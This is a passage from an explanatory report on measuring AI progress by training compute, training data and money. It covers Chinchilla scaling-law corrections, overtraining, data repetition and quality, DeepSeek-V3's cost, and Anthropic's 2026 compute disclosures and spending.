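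| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 140.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 137 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out three days apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.5 points higher with an estimated sixth of the compute, but unlike GPT-4.5, it had been trained in reasoning. The gap in scores may mean little, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Still, GPT-4.5 had no visible advantage despite using an estimated six times as much compute.

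Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was more capable. For a time, an operation spent on reasoning training improved a model far more than one spent on pretraining, so OpenAI could improve its models without using more compute in total. The drop in compute therefore doesn't show that extra compute had stopped helping.

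Other computation takes place outside the training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The full compute includes training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs, but most counts include only the student's training. Meta distilled its mid-sized Llama 4 Maverick from a much larger model, Behemoth. Epoch AI's figures are 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Maverick and 5.2 × 10²⁵ for a preview of Behemoth, so Maverick's own total is about 4 percent of its teacher's.

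Adding the teacher's compute to the student's only partly solves the problem, because a teacher can have more than one student. Meta also used Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 Scout. If an analyst adds all of Behemoth's compute to both students, the dataset counts the same operations twice, and dividing them between the students requires an arbitrary rule. Whether to include the teacher's compute depends on the purpose. A company that already has a teacher needs to know only how much more compute the student requires, while one starting from nothing has to count the teacher's compute as well.

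Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A model with 200 billion parameters needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, more than three times the 1.2 × 10¹¹ that a student model with 20 billion parameters needs to train on it once. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating the data amounted to about 25 percent of the pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its totals, but the European Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible, so the same model can have two correct totals.

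Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, used models to create whole practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and grading rules. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Both kinds of work are hard to place in a sum of pretraining and post-training operations.

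### How much progress came from inference

Training compute doesn't include the resources a model uses after it is trained. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost example needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many, 10¹⁶. The second answer may be much better, but the training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases. Tools such as web search or code execution can also improve answers without adding to training compute. In the comparison by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, OpenAI's o3 did substantially better with tools than without.

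Researchers disagree about how much of the progress since 2024 came from this extra inference compute. The share affects who pays for progress and when. A developer pays for better training once, and it improves every later answer. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of each task, so a model that needs it to score highly might be too expensive for everyday use.

The dispute is hard to settle because reasoning training makes long answers more useful. Suppose that two models earn these scores on a benchmark:

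| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40% | 50% |
| After reasoning training | 50% | 80% |

The total gain is 40 points, 20 of which appear only when the developer both lengthens the answers and adds the training. An analyst who lengthens the answers first will therefore credit inference with 10 points and training with 30, while one who adds the training first will credit training with 10 and inference with 30. Both splits are correct. A comparison such as GPT-4o against o1-high changes both at once, so it provides only two of the four scores.

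Falling prices are some evidence that longer reasoning doesn't explain nearly all progress in AI. If it did, a given level of capability would get cheaper only about as fast as computing does, which is about 1.5-fold a year, judging by chip performance per dollar. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI falls tenfold a year. Even if the true rate were half that, most of the fall would have to come from better models or more efficient ways of running them. But this argument applies to capabilities that already exist. The first model to reach a new level may still do so by using far more inference compute than its predecessor.

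Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also considered causes other than inference for the jump in capability in early 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes him as expecting that the new generation was "substantially driven by scaling up and/or improving pretraining". Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The analysis notes that Epoch AI's long-run trend gives roughly the same figure. But the agreement is weak support, because Greenblatt had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips went into one run.

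### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two names on the 2020 paper that linked loss to compute, later co-founded Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 they disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. As backslashN notes, McCandlish clarified that the compute figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

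Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses which measures developers could use to limit the pace of AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low compute totals to rapid algorithmic progress. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on its own research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it.

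McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive disadvantage but judged the issue too important to keep the information secret, partly because some laws use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold.

The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic did not give a figure for each model. Nesov points out that the strongest systems, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ for Mythos therefore remains possible. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic had three unreleased ones, the best of which scored 186.3 on the AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The statement does not transfer to other companies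 either, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but does not know their figures.

It is also unclear how the total accounts for contributions from other models. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 might have been partly distilled from Mythos. If so, a count of Opus 4.8's own training would leave out most of the compute its abilities depended on.

Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 series shows how far outsiders can be from the truth. He had guessed that the model used 650 billion parameters per token and was trained in 8-bit arithmetic on 120 tokens for each of those parameters. The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for these values. After Anthropic's disclosure, he changed his guess to 450 billion parameters, 60 tokens for each and 16-bit arithmetic, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total fell to about a quarter, but his estimate of the hardware fell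 only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because 16-bit operations take twice as long. Both estimates were consistent with what outsiders could see before the disclosure.

Public databases can't easily record Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's trend data, which run to September 2025, contain no Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet. Extrapolating from that model's 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4.4-fold growth a year would give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ for a leading Claude model at the start of 2026 and 4.5 × 10²⁶ by December, both above the threshold. A database also can't enter "below 10²⁶" for every model, because Anthropic didn't name the ones that fell below it. A careful analyst would give each model a range of possible values and require that most of the models fall below 10²⁶.

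The disclosure also affects how far the growth rate can be trusted. Epoch AI explicitly assumes that its estimates are unbiased. If outsiders had always overestimated compute by the same factor, the trend line would be too high but have the right slope, whereas errors that grew as companies became more secretive would also make the slope wrong. For example, if estimates were accurate in one year and four times too high three years later, true growth of 2.8-fold a year would look like 4.4-fold.

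## Counting training data

Some developers publish a token count without disclosing their compute, as Zhipu AI did for GLM-4. A token count can refer to several different quantities, though it may seem more reliable than an outsider's FLOP estimate.

### What a data count includes

Training data can be counted as tokens seen, which includes repeats and goes into the compute formula, or as unique tokens, which counts each passage once. The European Commission gives the example of a model that made 164 passes through 61 billion unique tokens, for a total of 10 trillion tokens seen. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes figures from Epoch AI, counts unique data points. The unit is words for language, images for vision and timesteps for games, so the numbers are comparable only within one field.

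Developers also filter text before training, removing duplicates, spam and badly extracted pages. The raw collection can be many times larger than the dataset used for training, and a developer could announce the size of either one.

Reinforcement learning has no natural token count. A model that attempts 10,000 coding tasks 100 times each, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt, trains on 10 billion tokens. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the tokens without adding any new tasks, and since the model writes the tokens itself, the count mostly measures compute. A developer could count tasks instead, or practice environments, each of which can hold thousands of tasks.

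### The Chinchilla formula

In the early 2020s most developers used extra compute to train larger models and kept the amount of data about the same. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. This followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

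In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To check this, they used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

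They also fitted a formula for pretraining loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word can't be fully predicted. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. With compute fixed, training on more tokens requires a smaller model, so the third term shrinks but the second grows.

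With 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, parameters times tokens must equal 10²⁴. A developer could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion, or one with 10 billion parameters on 100 trillion. For the middle option, the constants printed in the 2022 paper give 1.69 + 406.4/(10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(10¹³)^0.28, which is 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.09, or about 1.86. The table compares those constants with two later versions:

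| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Loss, 1 trillion tokens | Loss, 10 trillion | Loss, 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| Same fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.99 |

Under the printed constants, a hundredfold difference in data leaves the predicted loss unchanged, but those constants contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing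 them. The narrow confidence intervals were a sign of error, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The original fit implies that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, whereas the corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla.

The correction weakens the result in the first row. Going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens still hardly changes the loss, but going to 100 trillion now raises it by 0.07, to 1.99. That is a large increase, since by the corrected formula a developer who divided compute well could reach 1.99 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the budget.

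Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2 percent from those a standard formula gives for the same models. They refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, and neither the constants nor the 20-to-1 ratio changed meaningfully.

The ratio is therefore more reliable than the predicted losses, which are long extrapolations. The original fixed-compute experiments went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a two-thousandth of the budget in the example. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other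 constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When these fits were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Differences of a few hundredths in the table are too small to rely on.

### Why developers overtrain small models

Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it optimises nothing else. Developers also have to pay to run the model. In the refitted row, the models with 1 trillion and 100 billion parameters have almost the same predicted loss. If each later processes 10 trillion tokens for users, the larger one needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the smaller one 2 × 10²⁴. Including training, the totals are 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁴, so the smaller model processes the same number of tokens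 for users with less than a third of the total compute.

The smaller model in this example is overtrained, meaning it was trained on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* that developers can plan for overtraining. They used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, about 32 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter.

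Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the growth of the ratio at 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download. By August 2025, recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. These examples come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*:

| Model | Release | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
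| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |

The last four models were trained on almost the same number of tokens, yet Epoch AI's compute estimates range elevenfold, from 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B. The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models because it depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K2 looks slightly undertrained based on all its parameters, but heavily overtrained based on only those active for each token.

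### Repeated, filtered and rewritten text

The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new. When text is scarce, developers train on the same data several times, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) began a line of research into how much the repetition helps.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If two passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion fresh ones, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh token. They found that tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to one half after four or five passes when the model saw up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The models had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact thresholds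 may not hold for frontier models.

Repeating training data too many times can make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula that grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. They then used each formula to choose a model for the same budget of 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained both. The original formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, and the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The second model trained on 1.5 billion tokens instead of 5 billion and predicted text better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 against 20.4.

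The numbers of seen and unique tokens do not fully determine the loss. Chai and Xiong found that replaying each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The effect of repetition also changes after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when a model learns from long worked examples of reasoning, repeating a smaller set works better than adding more examples.

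Data quality matters at least as much as repetition. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three Nvidia runs, each with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The runs used different text collections, and their average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. The models could not be distinguished by their token counts or compute estimates.

Filtering can make a smaller dataset better than the larger one it came from. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes over heavily filtered text outperformed one pass over a collection ten times as large, once the researchers had adjusted the training recipe. *Language Models Improve When* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. Models trained on the top-ranked documents matched strong baselines with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute. The method also beat the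 baseline on benchmarks that were not used for ranking, so it did more than prepare models for particular questions.

Synthetic text makes it unclear which tokens count as unique. The best of the three Nvidia collections included web pages that a model had rewritten. If a developer rewrites 1 trillion tokens nine times, the original and the rewrites total 10 trillion tokens, with different wording but roughly the same facts. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that rewriting still helps partly because models recall a fact more reliably after seeing it worded in different ways. Rewritten text should therefore help more than exact repeats, but how much more depends on how it was rewritten. Outsiders often can't tell how much synthetic text a model was trained on. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a table of open-weight models, lists the number of synthetic tokens as "undisclosed"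 for xAI's Grok-1 and still to be determined for Databricks' DBRX.

### Did better data give Gopher its lead?

A participant in an online debate about algorithmic progress compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. While following Kaplan's advice on model size, Gopher (2021) matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia (both 2023) with roughly a tenth of the compute. The participant cited this as evidence of a large gain from better methods, although the published papers describe no technique that obviously explains it.

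Data quality is a strong rival explanation. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, a public collection with about 100 gigabytes of books. Gopher's private collection had about twenty times as much text from books (2.1 terabytes), plus 2.7 terabytes of news. HellaSwag tests everyday English prose, which books and news have plenty of. The Pile also contains a lot of code, patents and scientific papers.

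An experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this explanation. Researchers trained small models on public collections from different years. Models trained on the Pile scored lower on ten mostly multiple-choice tests than models trained on OpenWebText, an older and much smaller collection of web pages. Using the best collection, from 2025, instead of OpenWebText helped as much as using twelve times the compute. Data alone could therefore plausibly explain a tenfold gap between the Pile and a better collection, at least in small models.

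That isn't proof, because nobody in the debate had trained a model with Gopher's recipe on the Pile, or one with Pythia's recipe on Gopher's data. Better-tuned settings at DeepMind could therefore explain some or all of the lead. But ordinary progress in published methods can't explain it, because Gopher was the oldest of the three models.

### The case for data as the main driver

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters credit clever methods with gains that came from data. Its main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3 was trained on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that matched what people wanted the model to do. Developers have since added expert-written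 answers and exact copies of popular websites in which agents can practise. The essay acknowledges that it draws on experience and lacks detailed evidence. It proposes training models with old and new methods on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

The experiment on Patel's website combined seven recipes with seven text collections dating from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

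If these gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so they must overlap. Crediting recipes with their full 3.7-fold gain leaves about 4-fold for data, while crediting data with its full 12-fold gain leaves only 1.25-fold for recipes. Data contributes more in both cases, though only slightly more in the first.

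Scale is a bigger worry, because the compute budget in the Chinchilla example is 600,000 times larger than the largest one in this experiment. Small models have little capacity to spare, so carefully filtering out poor text probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Many improvements to training recipes keep very large runs stable, so they bring no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also covers only pretraining.

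Another argument is that growth in training data explains the growth in METR's time horizons. If a longer task is a chain of more subtasks, and a model fails each subtask with probability p, its chance of completing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2 percent, that chance falls to one half after about 34 subtasks, and at 1 percent after about 69. Halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon, so exponential growth in horizons means that failure rates have shrunk exponentially. Training data have also grown exponentially, and a model that has seen many similar subtasks is less likely to fail the next one. On this account, the failure rate falls as a power law in the amount of relevant data.

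The first half of this argument is better supported than the second. Toby Ord, a philosopher, found that a constant failure rate fits METR's results reasonably well. At a constant rate, a model that succeeds on 95 percent of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 46 percent of thirty-minute ones, because they contain fifteen times as many subtasks. That fits poorly with Fithian's finding that tasks hardly get more difficult between two and thirty minutes.

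The evidence linking training data to time horizons is that both grew exponentially, but so did compute and spending. Longer reasoning also extends time horizons without any new training data. The data account predicts that practice in software and mathematics should do little for skills such as medical discovery or negotiation, which could distinguish it from the other accounts. METR's tasks can't test this prediction because nearly all of them involve software.

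### How much human text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (*Will we run out of data?*, 2024) estimate the stock of usable public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. They project that overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027 at five times the Chinchilla ratio, and to 2025 at a hundred times.

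The 300 trillion figure includes repeated passes over the same text, which raised the estimate two- to fivefold, so it corresponds to perhaps 60 to 150 trillion different tokens. One of the European Commission's examples, a model with only 600 million parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If those were all different human-written tokens, they would be between a quarter and three-fifths of the supply.

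The estimate depends heavily on what counts as usable data. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the amount of such text about fivefold, after other researchers showed that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated books and papers. The estimated stock also leaves out private messages, images, video and synthetic text.

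A developer that had used up the text could still make progress for a while by enlarging the model without adding data. This reduces the second term of the Chinchilla formula but not the third. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains could match those from up to 100 times more compute before levelling off.

### What developers disclose about post-training

The tasks and graded attempts used in reinforcement learning depend less on public human text, but outsiders know far less about how much of this data exists. Epoch AI's table of training tokens shows how little developers disclose. For Llama 3.3 70B, Meta reported about 15 trillion pretraining tokens and "over 25M synthetically generated examples" for fine-tuning, plus an unstated amount of public instruction data. The developer of Yi-34B described the model's fine-tuning data only as small and "meticulously polished".

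Token counts can understate the importance of post-training data. If Meta's 25 million post-training examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 25 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the pretraining total. But post-training can greatly improve a model's scores, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

Published token counts reflect almost none of the investment in building practice environments for post-training. Llama 3-70B and Kimi K2 both have published counts of about 15 trillion tokens, although Moonshot built such environments for K2.

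## Counting money

Moonshot's practice environments barely affect K2's token count, but their cost is part of what the company spent. Money is the only one of the three measures that combines computing, data and people in a single total. However, "the cost of a model" can mean at least five different totals. From narrowest to widest, they are the rental price of the final training run, the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run used up, all development compute, development compute plus staff and data, and a company's capital spending on chips and buildings.

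### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The figure is plausible for what it covers. Epoch AI's compute estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP implies that each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 22 percent of the 8-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu use for the H800, which is within the 15 to 35 percent range they assume for utilisation in pretraining.

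But DeepSeek's figure covers only the narrowest of the five accounts, the final training run. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, roughly 900 times DeepSeek's figure, but only about $480 million of that went to final training runs. On the same account, then, OpenAI spent about 86 times as much as DeepSeek, though on several models rather than one.

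A company that owns its chips can instead count a share of their purchase price as the cost of each run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the run took about 57 days. Suppose each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, or $82 million in total. If the chips last four years and are always busy, each hour of use costs $1.14 per chip, and the run costs $3.2 million. If they sit idle half the time, the purchase price is spread over half as many working hours, and the run costs $6.4 million. Halving the assumed lifetime also doubles the cost. These figures exclude electricity and buildings, which a rental price includes along with the owner's profit.

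### Final runs as a share of research computing

In a March 2026 study, Denain and Wu estimated how much computing is left out when only the final training run is counted. MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), two smaller Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong that January and disclosed their spending on research computing. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the compute used in each final run, convert it to dollars and divide it by the disclosed total.

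The analysis compared each company's spending over one year with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, because developers pay for training before they release a model. It repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, the price of a chip-hour and any undisclosed compute figures. The results for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Spending period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
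|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on researching them. If Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million, final runs would account for nearly half of the total.

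Z.ai's disclosed total includes only computing services bought from other companies, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, so its true research total is higher and the share spent on final runs is lower. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The lower range makes each operation about three times as expensive, which matters most for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

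These are shares of spending, and shares of operations would differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a final run accounts for 10 percent of spending and experiments run at half its utilisation, the final run accounts for about 18 percent of operations.

Estimates for three companies, with wide error ranges, are not enough to show whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. They might, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's share fits this pattern, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, so some of the investment behind MiniMax's models appears in Anthropic's accounts.

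Even so, the shares give a rough idea of what DeepSeek's figure omitted. If V3's final run used between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of the research computing behind the model, the total computing cost was about $25–58 million, excluding staff and data.

### People, data and buildings

Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent 57 to 70 percent of their 2025 outlay on computing for research and customers, according to a breakdown by Epoch AI reproduced on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Even a perfect count of every operation the companies performed would miss the other 30 to 43 percent, which went to staff and other expenses.

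Including people and data matters because a developer can often use them in place of computing. Suppose three developers each spend $10 million, one on extra experiments, another on engineers who make its existing experiments run faster, and the third on doctors and lawyers who write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The three investments are equal in dollars, but only the experiments add much to a FLOP count, and the practice tasks might add a few million tokens to a data count.

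Company accounts also contain items that have little to do with building models. Anthropic's operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 included $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company's net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. That loss is a poor measure of investment in AI because it mostly reflects investors' demand for Anthropic's stock.

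Capital spending is an even less accurate measure of what a model costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Some of this pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the computing power also goes to other users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

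The company that pays for a data centre often isn't the one that trains models in it. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the added capacity would cost about $380 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Where OpenAI rents the capacity, its landlords record the construction as capital spending, and OpenAI records only the rent.

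### Computing bills at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026). That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

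OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. Anthropic's $40 billion is one quarter's spending multiplied by four, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic spent $15.5 billion in the second and third quarters combined, so its total for the calendar year will probably be well below $40 billion.

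These trends measure spending by whole companies, which is a poor guide to the investment in any one model. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at almost six times that rate. Yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is about three times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

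### Customers and researchers share the chips

The bill for the third quarter doesn't show how much was spent on serving customers and how much on research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, or 60 percent of its computing bill. Anthropic's revenue then rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, and serving the extra use requires more chips. Research's share of the bill may have fallen sharply, or Anthropic may have expanded research just as quickly.

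A company's total spending on computing doesn't show how much its spending on research has grown. Suppose that its computing bill rises from $10 billion to $40 billion. If research accounts for 60 percent of the bill in both years, research spending rises fourfold, from $6 billion to $24 billion. If research's share falls from 60 to 30 percent, research spending only doubles, to $12 billion.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed this as one of three measures for the public to track, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. The company described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

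Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, and AI-led research used about 12 percent, according to company figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Adding the two shares could count some work twice, since AI can also lead safety research.

Both percentages are shares of research computing, so outsiders have to guess how much of the total went to research before they can convert them to dollars. If research took 60 percent of the $9.9 billion total for a quarter, safety work would cost about $360 million. If it took 30 percent, safety work would cost about $180 million. A single week may also be unrepresentative, particularly if a large training run was under way. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, which would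 let them check such figures and track them over time.

### Scarcity raises the bill

Anthropic's computing bill rose 77 percent, from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, partly because of higher prices. The third-quarter bill included $5 billion for computing under short-term commitments, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic says in its filing that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

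Anthropic has not said how much more the short-term computing cost. If the price was double, the $5 billion spent on it bought what $2.5 billion would have under a long contract, and the whole bill bought computing worth $7.4 billion at long-contract prices. If Anthropic used only long contracts in the second quarter, its computing then rose by 32 percent while its bill rose by 77 percent.

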